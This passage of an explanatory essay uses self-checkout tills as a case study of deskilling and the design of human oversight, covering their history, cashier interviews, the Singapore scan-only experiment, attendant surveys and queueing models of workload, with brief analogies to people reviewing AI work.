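# Self-service checkouts, deskilling and the design of human oversight of AI at work

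## What self-checkout changed, and the terms needed to discuss it

A self-checkout is a till at which customers scan, bag and pay for their own goods. American supermarkets began to install them in 1986, and shops in many countries now have them. At an ordinary till, a cashier serves one customer at a time and handles every item. At a group of self-checkouts, the same employee, now an attendant, may watch six machines while customers do the scanning. The attendant clears errors, checks the age of anyone buying alcohol, and looks out for unpaid goods. For *Pseudo-Automation*, Moradi, Levy and Cheyre (2025) interviewed 22 current and former cashiers in the United States, one of whom described "one person watching six or seven people at one time".

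The title of that study is its term for technology that moves a task from an employee to an unpaid customer instead of having a machine do it. The employee's job, however, changes from doing the task to watching over it. Pilots and chemical plant operators went through a similar change decades earlier, and people who check the work of AI systems are going through one now.

### How a self-checkout works

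The Government of Canada's *Patent 2054851 Summary* (1993) reproduces a 1991 patent application that describes the basic self-checkout sequence. The customer scans an item's barcode and puts the item into a bag that rests on a scale. A computer looks up the product's expected weight in a table and compares it with the increase on the scale. If the two match, the customer goes on to the next item. Otherwise, the customer gets a spoken or on-screen prompt, and the same prompt appears at the attendant's station. The attendant can talk to the customer over an intercom, or override the machine by entering a command or a product code. After bagging the last item, the customer pays at the machine or at the attendant's station. Lifting the bag off the scale before the computer registers the payment sets off a warning.

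Most machines today work in much the same way. As Moradi and colleagues describe them, they have a touchscreen, a scanning area and a bagging area, and they require an employee's permission before a customer can cancel a scanned item or buy alcohol. Some shops have added cameras and software that compares what the customer scanned with what went into the bag.

Loose fruit and vegetables have no barcode, so somebody has to identify them, usually the customer, who picks from a menu. In *AI in Context* (2019), Mateescu and Elish describe a visit to a suburban supermarket where one of them put bananas on the scanner and saw the right code appear at once. When she told the attendant how clever the machine was, the attendant laughed and explained that she had seen the bananas and typed in the code herself from her own station.

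The scale checks only whether the bag got heavier by the right amount, so it misses many problems. *Self-Checkout Loss* (Gamman, Thorpe and colleagues, 2020) lists several. A customer may leave an item in the trolley, so it never reaches the scale. A customer buying several flavours of cat food may scan one tin repeatedly to save time, which costs the shop nothing but makes its stock records wrong. Another may scan everything correctly and leave without paying. A store manager whom Andrews interviewed for *The End of the (Checkout) Line?* gave the example of a customer who weighs five pounds of shrimp as bananas, at 79 cents a pound instead of $10.99. The scale reads the weight accurately, but the price is wrong. The manager said the store kept one person on every four machines for this reason.

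### From Piggly Wiggly to the present

Shops were handing work to their customers long before they had machines to help. In a grocery of the nineteenth or early twentieth century, the customer gave a list to a clerk, who measured out and packed the goods. In 1916, Clarence Saunders opened the first Piggly Wiggly in Memphis, Tennessee, where customers took packaged goods from the shelves themselves. This replaced the clerks but not the cashier. Individual packaging, barcodes and electronic scanners later made the cashier's task simple enough for customers to do too.

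The first self-checkouts went into Kroger supermarkets in Atlanta in 1986. *Please Wait, Help is on the Way* (Eom and Schneider, 2024) quotes a description from the time of a "revolution in the supermarket" that would cut labour costs and shorten queues. CheckRobot's early lanes did not take payment. Schoenburg (1990), reporting for the Associated Press from a trade convention, wrote that customers scanned their goods and then paid a central cashier, and that the conveyor ran backwards if anyone put an unscanned item on it. The savings were slow to come. According to a press article quoted in a 1991 patent application, CheckRobot said one cashier could handle three to eight lanes, but stores needed a cashier for every two, plus other employees to help confused customers.

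Self-checkout spread around the turn of the century. The usual figures, which Moradi and colleagues take from a 2004 newspaper article, are that 6% of American supermarkets had it in 1999 and 38% in 2003. These are probably percentages of companies rather than shops, because Karolefski (2002) gives the same 6% for 1999 as the share of chains with at least 11 stores that used self-checkout in at least one of them. That measure counts a chain with one trial store the same as a chain with machines in every store. Kroger, one of the first adopters, had self-checkout in only about 300 of its 2,300 stores in late 2003, and Safeway was trying it in three of roughly 1,700, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Self-Scan Checkouts Register With Grocers*.

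It is uncertain how common self-checkouts were at first. Supermarket News reported a 1999 survey in which 14% of the larger companies already had them, in about a quarter of their stores. Shoppers' answers may be a better guide to what stores had. *Food Retailers Offering More Takeout, Self-Scanning, Fuel Pumps, Drive-Thru Pharmacies* (2004), a release from FMI, the American food retailers' trade association, reported that 31% of shoppers said their store offered self-scanning, up from 8% in an earlier year. Adoption grew fast on all of these measures, and *Self-Checkout* (Gallagher, 2005) reported that 45.6% of food retailers had the machines in at least one store by 2005.

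Retailers expanded self-checkout again during the Covid-19 pandemic because they wanted to limit contact between people and struggled to find staff. According to a 2023 industry report, 96% of American grocery stores had self-checkout, which handled 29% of transactions. Markenson (2026), in *Stats and Facts from FMI's Signature Operations Benchmarking Report*, reports that self-checkout handled one-third of American grocery transactions and cashier lanes about 60%. A 2026 University of Leicester study of 39 large retailers found that self-checkout handled an average of 54% of transactions in stores that have the machines. Those transactions bring in only 41% of sales, according to RetailDetail, because customers with full trolleys still tend to go to a cashier. By early 2024, however, Target, Walmart and Dollar General had all cut back on self-checkout, often citing theft.

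### Three meanings of deskilling

Whether these changes have "deskilled" checkout work depends on which of three meanings is intended. The word can mean that a job now requires less skill, which one can show by comparing its tasks before and after. It can mean that a person has lost a skill through lack of practice (also called skill decay), which one can show only by testing that person, ideally more than once. Or it can mean that newcomers never acquire a skill their predecessors had, which one can show by comparing people who trained with the machine and people who trained without it.

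Arguments about cashiers have mostly concerned how much skill the job requires. Andrews traces the "deskilling thesis" to Harry Braverman, who argued in 1974 that employers use technology to break skilled work into pieces that unskilled workers can do, which lowers wages and gives management more control. The opposing view is that new technology on balance raises the skill that work demands. Andrews interviewed fifteen managers and a union president at one regional supermarket chain and reached a conclusion between the two, that self-checkout reduced the need for routine tasks such as scanning and increased the need for supervision. This is a reasonable reading, but it rests largely on what managers said, and Andrews did not test anybody's skills.

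The other two meanings can also apply to cashiers, though they seem to matter less. An attendant who rarely scans will presumably get slower at it, and someone who starts work in a shop with few staffed lanes may never get fast. However, the cashiers Moradi and colleagues interviewed had all worked at both kinds of checkout in the same store, so they had at least some practice at each. A missed scan also costs the retailer only €2.50 on average, according to the University of Leicester figures.

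With pilots, doctors and programmers, the concern is more about people's skills than about how much skill the job requires. A pilot's licence and a doctor's qualifications may demand as much as ever while the skill behind them weakens. A pilot who leaves most of the flying to the autopilot could become worse at flying by hand. A doctor who always reads scans with a computer's help could become worse at reading them alone, and a trainee who has always had that help may never learn to. All three meanings of deskilling could apply to programmers. Employers may turn the job into reviewing AI-written code, experienced programmers may lose fluency, and beginners may never learn to track down a fault unaided. How often any of this happens, and how badly, has to be measured in each occupation. The difference between losing a skill and never learning it also matters for training, because a refresher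 session can restore a lost skill but does little for someone who never had it.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The best-known account of why automation might have these effects is *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. The paper is mainly about process industries such as chemical plants, with some examples from aircraft.

The argument begins with a designer who thinks the human operator is unreliable and so automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These may be an arbitrary collection, and taking away the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder. Broadly, the operator now has to monitor the automatic system and take over, or call someone who can, when it fails.

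Taking over requires skills that monitoring does not exercise. An experienced plant operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots, and the process swings back and forth around the target. Bainbridge argues that an experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. Monitoring also weakens operators' knowledge, because people recall most easily what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Yet operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, and they then need more skill than average.

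An operator who has only been monitoring the plant and must suddenly act also lacks a picture of its present state. People who control a process by hand have a sense of what it is doing and what it will do next, but this takes time to build up. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get it.

Citing experiments that Norman Mackworth published in 1950, Bainbridge says that people monitoring a system can keep up effective visual attention for only about half an hour when very little is happening. Operators therefore need an alarm to alert them to problems, and somebody must notice if the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. A company also installs a computer because it makes certain decisions faster or better than the operator,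 and then asks the operator to confirm that those decisions are correct. Even an attentive operator cannot follow the decisions as they happen and can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

The first people to monitor a new automated system are often former manual operators who still have their old skills, but later generations will not have those skills. The more reliable the system is, the less practice anyone gets, so the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

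Much of this is reasoning supported by a few earlier studies, and Bainbridge reports the point about later generations only as "some concern". *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review using case studies from three fields, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

Bainbridge's argument fits the checkout in part. Telling shrimp from bananas is exactly the sort of task that a designer leaves to a person. But Bainbridge also observes that operators gain plenty of experience from frequent alarms, and self-checkouts raise alerts all day, so an attendant is unlikely to forget how to clear one. The checkout is more like Bainbridge's control room when an item stays in the trolley and no alert sounds.

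### Human in the loop and human oversight

A common response to such worries is to keep a person involved in the process. A human in the loop is a person whose check or approval is part of how an automated system operates. Human oversight means monitoring an automated system with the ability to understand, correct or stop it. A self-checkout attendant does both. The attendant is in the loop because a customer cannot buy wine without their approval, and provides oversight by watching the whole area and stepping in when something looks wrong. In other jobs, a person may have only one of these roles. A clerk who has to click "approve" on every decision without seeing the reasons is in the loop but oversees very little. An engineer who can shut a system down has oversight, but is outside the loop if they don't approve individual decisions.

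The person's presence does not mean that errors will be found in either case. The person has to be looking at the right moment, be able to tell a wrong result from a right one, and have the time and authority to act. Bainbridge's argument gives reasons to doubt all of these except authority. Shops with attendants on duty still lose stock. The University of Leicester researchers found missed scans in 1% to 4.8% of transactions, but we cannot tell from that rate how many the attendants noticed. Judging a human check requires knowing what share of the errors the person catches, so someone has to find out by other means how many errors there were.

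The design of the check also matters, as an example from the 1991 patent application shows. After the customer has paid, the attendant's screen shows a camera picture of the floor, the trolley and the scanner, in case any goods are there. The inventor considered it an advantage that checking the picture takes the attendant only a second. In one version, the attendant must press a key to accept the picture before the customer can take the bags without setting off a warning. In the other, the system treats the picture as accepted unless the attendant presses "reject", so an attendant busy at another machine approves the sale without looking.

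## How checkout work is divided between customer, machine and attendant

At a supermarket checkout, someone has to scan each item, pack the goods and take payment, and the shop also wants someone to notice any unscanned items. A cashier at a staffed till does nearly all of this, while a self-checkout leaves most of it to the customer. *Automation Enables Specialization* (Gong and Png, 2023) describes a third arrangement, the scan-only till, which supermarkets in Japan, China and Singapore have adopted. A cashier scans and packs the goods, and the customer then pays at a separate machine.

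| Task | Staffed till | Self-checkout | Scan-only till |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan the goods | Cashier | Customer | Cashier |
| Look up and add the prices | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Pack | Cashier or another employee | Customer | Cashier |
| Pay | Customer pays cashier | Customer pays machine | Customer pays machine |
| Look for unscanned goods | Cashier | Scale, cameras and attendant | Cashier |
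| Check a customer's age | Cashier | Attendant | Cashier |

A self-checkout automates less than it seems to. All modern tills look up prices, so what the machine adds is mainly taking payment and checking the weight of the bag. Scanning and packing pass from the cashier to the customer, which is why Moradi, Levy and Cheyre call self-checkout pseudo-automation.

Some shops have automated the scanning too. Self-checkouts at the clothing chain Uniqlo read radio tags on the goods, and Amazon's "Just Walk Out" system uses cameras and sensors to work out what each shopper has taken. People may have done more of the work in Amazon's system than shoppers realised. Moradi and colleagues cite a 2024 report in *The Information* that about 1,000 workers in India manually reviewed roughly 70% of transactions in 2022. Amazon denied that people were watching shoppers remotely and said these workers were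 labelling data for its AI.

### The attendant's job, and the cashier's

Moradi and colleagues interviewed 22 cashiers who worked in 15 American states, in places ranging from supermarkets to dollar stores. They recruited the first ten through a workers' rights organisation and the Reddit forum r/retailhell. Because people recruited that way might be unusually hostile to self-checkout or to their managers, the researchers recruited the other twelve through a Facebook advertisement aimed at retail workers. They noticed no meaningful difference between the two groups.

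Mateescu and Elish interviewed and observed unionised grocery staff and managers in Los Angeles in 2018. Their 15 interviews and roughly ten hours of observation also covered farming, so the grocery findings come from a small number of people.

Both studies found that attendants struggle with demands from several customers at once. One cashier told Moradi and colleagues about running between machines to check identification and take off discounts while managers pressed for customers to move through quickly. Lisa, a Los Angeles cashier with 24 years in the trade, said that customers who need help often freeze halfway through instead of asking for it, so she has to watch their body language while answering questions from other shoppers who gather at her station. Thieves can take advantage of attendants' divided attention. A cashier at a large grocery chain described people working together,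 with one deliberately setting off an alert to draw the attendant to the wrong machine.

At quiet times the attendant may have almost nothing to do. A cashier in rural Pennsylvania found the job boring most of the time and stressful when it got busy, and another played games on his phone when the manager was away. Interviewees disagreed about whether the job was better than working a staffed till. Some liked the variety or the chance to stand still, while others preferred to be busy all the time.

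A cashier at a staffed till serves every customer, most of whom have no problem, but a self-checkout attendant usually meets customers because something has gone wrong. Andrews cites a 2006 study by retail analysts in which customers needed help one time in three. A cashier in California thought customers made more mistakes because they weren't being paid to get it right. Checking for theft is also less routine for attendants. Cashiers learn set procedures, such as "BOB" for "bottom of the basket" and "LISA" for "look inside for all items", while an attendant has to judge from a distance whether somebody has missed something.

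Moradi and colleagues found a third change at the staffed tills, where customers with full trolleys tend to go. Some interviewees said they now did more lifting, scanning and bagging, often without help, while managers timed them and the next customer grew impatient.

The University of Leicester figures give a rough idea of how large this effect could be. If self-checkouts handle 54% of transactions but only 41% of sales, staffed tills handle 46% of transactions and 59% of sales. The average purchase at a staffed till is worth about 1.7 times the average at a self-checkout, and 28% more than the average across all tills. Value is an imperfect guide to effort, since a bottle of whisky costs more than a sack of potatoes. Still, a cashier could find each customer harder work than before, even if the till itself hasn't changed. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) considers whether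 AI will similarly take the easy calls in call centres and leave people with only the draining ones, but reports finding little Indian evidence on the question.

### Scapegoating and hyperservicing

Attendants have to police customers while being pleasant to them, and some customers become hostile. Moradi and colleagues identified two ways of coping. The first is scapegoating, or blaming the machine. An attendant checking a possible theft might say "you know how computers are" so that the customer does not feel accused. A manager at a health-food shop said staff would run after customers who left without paying and tell them their card hadn't gone through.

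The second is hyperservicing, or watching customers under the guise of giving them extra help. A worker at a home-improvement store called it "customer servicing them to death". Staff would ask suspected thieves what they were building and whether they had found everything they needed. He said people then often abandoned a trolley of expensive goods near the front of the shop and left.

Scapegoating usually follows an alert, which gives the attendant a reason to go over. Hyperservicing may not trigger an alert, so the attendant has to decide whether to step in at all. Moradi and colleagues suggest that more accurate machines could create a new difficulty, because an attendant can no longer smooth things over by blaming the machine if everyone believes it is nearly always right.

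These interviews are good evidence that such problems and techniques exist, but not of how common they are. Nearly all the interviewees were still working as cashiers, so people who had quit or lost their jobs are largely missing. The researchers also heard only the employees' side of these encounters.

### Deskilling, upgrading or a mixture

Whether the attendant's job takes more skill than the cashier's is part of the dispute over Braverman's deskilling thesis, that employers simplify jobs to cut wages and gain control. Kunst (2019), in *Deskilling among manufacturing production workers*, quotes Braverman's claim that "the capitalist mode of production systematically destroys all-around skills where they exist". Supporters of the opposing view, the upgrading thesis, expect new technology to raise demand for skilled workers relative to unskilled ones. The view between them, which Andrews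 calls the mixed-effects position, is that technology removes the need for some skills and creates a need for others.

Research on other industries has not settled whether technology raises or lowers the skill that work requires. Spenner (1983), in *Deciphering Prometheus*, found that studies of the whole economy suggested little net change in skill, while case studies showed larger changes in both directions within particular sectors. Kunst thinks both may be true of manufacturing, where the growth in demand for skill has been among white-collar staff. A study of a few supermarkets can show what happened to one job, but it is weak evidence about technology in general.

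Andrews studied a chain with about 200 stores and 30,000 employees in the north-eastern United States, using the pseudonym "SuperFood". Andrews interviewed managers and the union president over six months, watched staff and customers for several months, and consulted employment statistics. The study covered seven stores in two suburban counties, which Andrews chose for variety rather than at random.

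The managers thought running self-checkouts was easy, and two said a cashier could learn it in about an hour. Training for ordinary tills had also become much shorter. One manager remembered three days of intensive training when he started. His own recruits spent two or three hours on a computer simulation and an hour or two working beside an experienced cashier, and had their own till by their second day.

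This gives the deskilling thesis some support, but self-checkout may have contributed little to the deskilling, because barcodes and scanners had already simplified the cashier's work so much that little skill was left to remove. Braverman's point about control does not fit attendants very well either. Mateescu and Elish explain that barcode scanners let shops count how many items a cashier scanned per hour. At a self-checkout, the customer does the scanning, and Moradi and colleagues found that this relieved attendants of some of the pressure to be fast.

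An hour's training is also hard to reconcile with the upgrading thesis. The machines do need skilled technicians, but SuperFood hired an outside company for repairs, so its own employees did not get those jobs. But a sales manager told Mateescu and Elish, "Usually, we want our most experienced cashiers on these robots", which is odd if anyone can learn the job in an hour.

The likely explanation is that dealing with customers is harder to learn than operating the machine. Most of the people Moradi and colleagues interviewed had received little training in preventing theft and had learned how to handle it over time. Some attendants also use skills that their employers did not teach them. Luis, a Los Angeles cashier in his fifties, had once repaired equipment for a living, so he unjammed the cash dispensers even though this was not part of his official job. Mateescu and Elish conclude that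 self-service technologies have "reconfigured" cashiers' skills and responsibilities rather than reduced them, and that employers usually neither acknowledge nor pay for the new ones. Training time is therefore a poor measure of how much skill the job takes, because it mostly reflects how much the employer is willing to teach.

The mixed-effects position fits the evidence best, but it is also the easiest of the three to support, because almost any new machine removes some tasks and adds others. A stronger conclusion would require weighing the skills cashiers no longer need against those they now need, and none of these three studies measured either. Their findings may also depend on whom they asked. Andrews's managers said they scheduled as many hours as before, whereas a cashier quoted in Brookings' *Black Friday shopping season sheds light on self-checkout* said self-checkout had cut staff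 hours.

### The Singapore experiment

Gong and Png measured cashiers' work in a Singapore supermarket group with 44 stores, four of which temporarily had both scan-only and conventional tills. For 38 days in December 2017 and May 2018, store managers moved cashiers between the tills daily so that the researchers could compare each cashier's speed at the two kinds. Nobody told the cashiers about the experiment. The tills recorded the timing of 152,246 transactions by 38 cashiers.

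Cashiers who do not take payment will serve more customers, but Gong and Png were more interested in whether they also scan faster. Their preferred estimate is that cashiers scanned 10.9% faster at scan-only tills (95% confidence interval 4.7% to 16.6%).

On simple averages, however, cashiers were slower at scan-only tills, scanning 14.0 items a minute compared with 14.7 at conventional ones. Gong and Png attribute this to a few extremely high speeds, and they used logarithms to reduce the influence of these. Scan-only tills then had a 6% advantage, which was not statistically significant. The advantage became larger and clearer once they allowed for differences between cashiers and between times of the week. The result depends on these adjustments, but it changed little when the researchers tried other ways of analysing the data.

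They explain the faster scanning with a model of a job that has two tasks. Let e1 be the effort a cashier puts into scanning, e2 the effort put into taking payment, and C(e1, e2) the total cost of this effort to the cashier. The marginal cost of scanning, ∂C/∂e1, is the extra cost of slightly more scanning effort. The model's prediction depends on the cross-partial derivative, ∂²C/∂e1∂e2, which is how much this marginal cost changes when the cashier puts more effort into payment. If it is positive, which economists call "increasing differences", working harder at one task makes extra effort at the other more costly. If it is negative, perhaps because people enjoy variety, each task makes the other easier.

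As an invented example, suppose that a cashier's cost of effort is C = e1² + e2² + e1e2, where e1 is effort on scanning and e2 is effort on payment. The cross-partial is 1, and the marginal cost of scanning is 2e1 + e2. A cashier who puts 4 units of effort into scanning and 2 into payment has a marginal cost of scanning of 10. If a machine takes over payment, e2 falls to zero and the marginal cost falls to 8. If an extra unit of scanning effort is worth 10, it now makes sense to raise scanning effort to 5 units, where the marginal cost is 10 again.

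A shop could also separate the tasks by having one employee scan and another take payment. The trouble is that two people have to coordinate, and one may stand idle while waiting for the other. The model represents this with a number κ, which is at least 1 and inflates the effort each person has to make. The three arrangements then have these costs:

- One person doing both tasks: C(e1, e2)
- Two people doing one task each: C(κe1, 0) + C(0, κe2)
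- A person scanning and a machine taking payment: C(e1, 0) + me2 + F

In these sums, m is the machine's running cost per unit of effort and F is its fixed cost. The third arrangement can be the cheapest even if the machine is no better than a person at taking payment, as long as the two tasks interfere with each other enough to offset the fixed cost. None of the sums includes the customer's effort, although Gong and Png say managers should account for any mental effort they shift to customers.

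Data from the conventional tills support the idea that scanning and collecting payment interfere with each other. When cashiers scanned 1% faster, they took about 0.66% longer to collect payment, though the confidence interval is wide (0.07% to 1.25%). To estimate this, Gong and Png used the quantity of packaged vegetables in each purchase. The easy-to-scan barcodes on these items speed up scanning but should not affect how long payment takes.

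The slowest cashiers also gained the most from scan-only tills, as the model predicts if those cashiers find it hardest to do both tasks. Some of that pattern could be a statistical artefact, because if chance makes a cashier look slower than they really are at a conventional till, their improvement at a scan-only till will look too large.

Gong and Png tested several other explanations for the faster scanning at scan-only tills. Cashiers did not get faster with more practice at these tills, and neither tiredness nor help with packing explained the difference. Switching less often between tasks may have accounted for some of it. The supermarket would not share customer data, so the researchers could not fully rule out the possibility that quicker customers chose the scan-only tills, but purchases were similar at both kinds of till. The study also included no tills where one employee scanned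 and another took payment, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the machine from the effect of doing only one task. They measured cashiers' scanning speed but not whether they made more mistakes.

A cashier at a conventional till took on average 0.532 minutes to scan a purchase and 0.126 minutes to take payment, enough to serve 1.52 customers a minute if another was always ready. Gong and Png calculate that a cashier who only scanned could serve 2.11. Of the extra 0.59 customers a minute, 0.36 come from not having to take payment and 0.23 from faster scanning. In practice, cashiers served only about 21% more customers per hour, presumably because the next customer is not always ready. The group later converted all its stores, and Gong and Png estimate that the payment machines would pay for themselves in a little over four years.

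### When workers welcome deskilling

In the Singapore stores, the machine took over what Gong and Png regard as the more skilled of the cashier's tasks, leaving cashiers only to scan. Ong and Png (2019), in *Automation, Deskilling, and Labor Supply*, call this "technological deskilling" and found that cashiers liked it, valuing the scan-only job at 4.1% of their wages and supplying 11% more work. According to a related study, *Redesigning Jobs by Automating Disfavored Tasks Benefits Workers*, scan-only work also lowered cashiers' heart rates by 3.5%.

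Cashiers may be glad to lose the skilled task of handling cash partly because mistakes can cost them money. Png says in *Cashiers need to be compensated with wage premium to handle cash payments* (NUS Business School, 2021) that cashiers often have to make up any shortfall from their own pockets.

The preference figures count against the assumption that deskilling always harms the worker, but they are weaker evidence against Braverman's argument about employers. Ong and Png advise managers who are short of front-line staff to consider deskilling jobs, partly because it can support "a low-cost strategy". This is close to what Braverman said employers would do. A cashier could prefer the new job today and still find later that it pays less because more people can do it. We cannot tell from the preference figures whether that happens.

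The experiment has limited bearing on self-checkout attendants. A scan-only cashier stops taking payment but still practises scanning all day, while an attendant gives up both and takes on several new tasks, including helping customers, approving sales and watching for theft. If these tasks interfere with one another as scanning and payment seem to, an attendant will do each one worse when busy with the others. This is a reasonable prediction from the model, but Gong and Png did not test it.

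### Who decides the division

The technology sets some limits on how a shop can divide the work. A scale cannot tell shrimp from bananas, and a machine that cannot check a customer's age needs a person nearby. Within these limits, shops have made very different choices. An American supermarket with self-checkouts has customers scan and pay. The Singapore group also had machines that could take payment, but its cashiers still did the scanning. This was partly because the government had restricted the hiring of foreign workers, and the group hoped that an easier job would attract local people.

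A manager at SuperFood, an American chain, told Andrews that the company wanted no more than about 17% or 18% of its business to go through self-checkouts, because it valued personal service. At another American chain's store in Los Angeles, which Mateescu and Elish visited, staff were trying to raise the proportion of shoppers using self-checkout to 30%, and workers complained that higher management kept increasing the targets.

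A shop can also influence customers' choices by changing how many staffed tills it opens. Some Los Angeles cashiers believed that managers deliberately let queues grow so that people would give up and use the machines. Toronto Metropolitan University (2026) cites similar complaints from the United Food and Commercial Workers, a grocery workers' union, that some companies understaffed their tills and required employees to send customers to self-checkout. A Los Angeles store manager said instead that the machines free cashiers to help elsewhere in the shop and that a person is still there for anyone who wants one. Either way, the number of people using self-checkout is not a straightforward measure of how many prefer it.

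Unions have also had some say. SuperFood's contract required the company to tell the union before installing electronic checkout systems and barred it from removing existing employees from the payroll because of them. The company could still leave posts empty when people left, and one manager said he had done so. Individual workers generally had less influence. Mateescu and Elish contrast grocery staff, who had little or no choice about the technology they used, with the family farmers in the same study, who could at least decide whether to buy a new system.

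Some shops have since moved scanning away from the checkout. With Kroger's "Scan, Bag, Go", customers scan goods with a phone or handheld scanner as they take them from the shelves. An employee at one of its supermarkets told Mateescu and Elish that this made it harder to help people. The device would notify a customer that an employee was coming, but its location signal was often imprecise, and the customer might have wandered off by the time anyone arrived. In a conventional self-checkout area, one attendant can see all the machines, but the shop still has to choose how many machines the attendant oversees. Lisa's supermarket had four on one side of the tills and six on the other, and she hated working the side with six.

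## Watching several machines at once: workload and false alarms

Many attendants share Lisa's dislike of watching six machines. *Working on the ‘Front Line’ of Retail Self-checkout* (2022) reports a survey of 6,170 attendants at nine large retailers in Europe, the United States and Australia. Adrian Beck, an emeritus professor at the University of Leicester, conducted it for ECR Retail Loss, a group of retailers and manufacturers that commissions research on lost stock.

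Most of the attendants (59%) usually worked alone, 17% usually worked with colleagues, and the rest said it depended on how busy they were. Of those who worked alone, 28% watched up to four machines, 34% watched five or six, and 38% watched at least seven, including 16% who watched nine or more.

Beck also asked staff whether they could monitor all their machines effectively. 37% said yes, 38% said they could when it was not busy, and 25% said they could not. The share who said yes was 47% among those with one to four machines and 26% among those with nine or more.

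An earlier survey of 955 attendants at six British retailers, reported in ECR Retail Loss' *The Impact and Control of Losses at the Self Checkout* (2011), found a steeper drop on much the same question. The share who said they could monitor their machines effectively was 54% among those with four machines, 37% among those with six and 18% among those with eight or more, though the last group had only 76 people.

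Workload clearly depends on more than the number of machines, since even in 2022 more than half of attendants with four or fewer could not cope at busy times. Beck points out that one attendant's four machines may handle far more customers than another's, with sharper peaks, and that a shop that needs no age checks and does not weigh the bags will probably have far fewer alerts.

Managers and attendants roughly agree on how many machines one attendant should watch. In the 2022 survey, 53% of attendants thought they could handle up to four, and another 31% said five or six. In ECR Retail Loss' *Self-Checkout in Retail* (2018), ten retailers recommended five or six. Many attendants who worked alone in 2022 were therefore watching more machines than either group recommended.

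### Training in 2011 and 2022

Attendants seem to get less training than they used to. In 2011, 93% had received some training, and about two-thirds of those had at least a full day. In 2022, 74% had received some, and 60% of those had half a day or less, including 35% who had only about an hour.

The two surveys covered different retailers, and the 2011 one was entirely British, so some of the drop may come from who took part. Still, the drop fits what the managers at SuperFood told Andrews, that an hour was enough to learn the machines.

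Attendants with more training were more likely to say they could cope. Of those with at least a day of training, 53% said so, compared with 35% of those with an hour or so and 24% of those who had none or were unsure whether they had any. Part of this gap could be due to workload, because people who worked on self-checkout only when it was busy were less likely to have had training.

### How far to trust the survey

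Beck could reach attendants only through retailers that agreed to take part, and he says the respondents are not representative of their countries. One retailer supplied 3,072 of the responses, about half, so its staffing and machines strongly influence the results. Everseen, which sells checkout-monitoring systems, paid for part of the research. A finding that attendants cannot cope unaided would serve its commercial interests, though it would equally serve a trade union's.

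The answers are also attendants' opinions about their own workload. Nearly all of them (96%) thought extra staff would be effective, which Beck himself finds unsurprising. The surveys are good evidence that many attendants feel overstretched, and that this is more common among those with more machines. But neither survey tested how many unscanned items attendants noticed, and neither shows how much more a shop loses when it moves from four machines per person to eight.

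### How alerts fill an attendant's time

Simple arithmetic shows why a few extra machines might make such a difference. In the 2022 survey, 62% of attendants said age checks came up many times an hour, and 59% said the same of removing security tags and 56% of weight alerts. "Many times an hour" is too vague to calculate with, so the numbers that follow are invented.

Suppose each machine raises 12 alerts an hour, and the attendant takes 40 seconds to walk over and clear each one. Each machine then takes up eight minutes of the attendant's time per hour. Six machines take up 48 minutes, or 80% of the hour. Eight would take up 64 minutes, or 107%, so one person could not keep up with them.

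Customers will have to wait well before that point, because alerts come at irregular times and sometimes bunch together. Queueing theory has a standard formula for the average wait:

average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × service time

Here ρ (rho) is the share of time the attendant is busy, and the service time is the average time to clear an alert. The formula assumes that alerts arrive at random and that most clear quickly while a few take much longer. With six machines, ρ is 0.8, so the average wait is 4 × 40 seconds, or 160 seconds. A seventh machine raises ρ to 0.93 and the wait to 560 seconds, over nine minutes. With eight machines, the queue grows for as long as the shop stays busy.

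This overstates the problem, because the formula also assumes that new alerts arrive at the same rate however long the queue is. A stalled self-checkout cannot raise another alert until the attendant clears the first. If three of six machines have stalled, only the other three can add to the queue, and the queue can never exceed six alerts.

Another standard model allows for this. Let N be the number of machines and r the service time divided by the average time a machine runs between alerts. Here r is 40/300. The chance that no machine needs help is 1 divided by the sum of N!/(N − n)! × rⁿ over every n from 0 to N. For six machines this is 36%, so the attendant is busy 64% of the time. The table compares the two models.

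| Machines | Attendant's time needed | Average wait, simple formula | Average wait, allowing for stalled machines | Average number of machines stalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 46 seconds | 17 seconds | 0.6 |
| 6 | 80% | 160 seconds | 36 seconds | 1.2 |
| 7 | 93% | 560 seconds | 48 seconds | 1.6 |
| 8 | 107% | No limit | 64 seconds | 2.1 |

In the second model, waits grow much more slowly, but the shop gets less from each machine it adds. With eight machines, about two are out of action at any moment, so going from six machines to eight gives customers only a little over one extra working machine.

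Adding machines leaves the attendant less time to watch for theft and mistakes. An attendant with four machines has about 33 minutes an hour free from alerts, or eight minutes per machine. With six machines, the free time drops to 22 minutes, or less than four per machine, and with eight it drops to 12 minutes, or about a minute and a half per machine. Going from four machines to eight therefore cuts the watching time for each one by around four-fifths. Anyone who answers requests from several machines, including a person supervising several AI agents, faces the same trade-off, though the times may be very different.

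Some attendants likewise said in the 2011 survey that thieves wait until staff are busy at another till. The report warns that attendants who constantly deal with problems become "reactive problem solvers rather than proactive guardians of control". Watching for misuse is also the task they are most likely to drop, since only 18% of attendants in 2022 ranked it as their most important role, compared with 55% who chose helping shoppers.

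Some attendants also have to check the shopping of customers who use handheld scanners. The system picks which customers to check, and the attendant usually rescans a few items from the trolley. According to ECR Retail Loss's 2018 report, attendants found an error in 2.88% of 17 million such partial checks. When one retailer rescanned everything in 20,000 randomly chosen trolleys, it found an error in 43.4% of them. Partial checks evidently miss most of the trolleys that contain a mistake. Even if that retailer's customers were unusually careless, their carelessness is unlikely to explain a fifteenfold difference. Beck expects attendants to cut the checks even shorter when other customers are waiting.

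### Watching when little happens

In a quiet shop, the attendant has plenty of time to watch but may see nothing wrong for hours, and people are bad at watching for problems that rarely occur.

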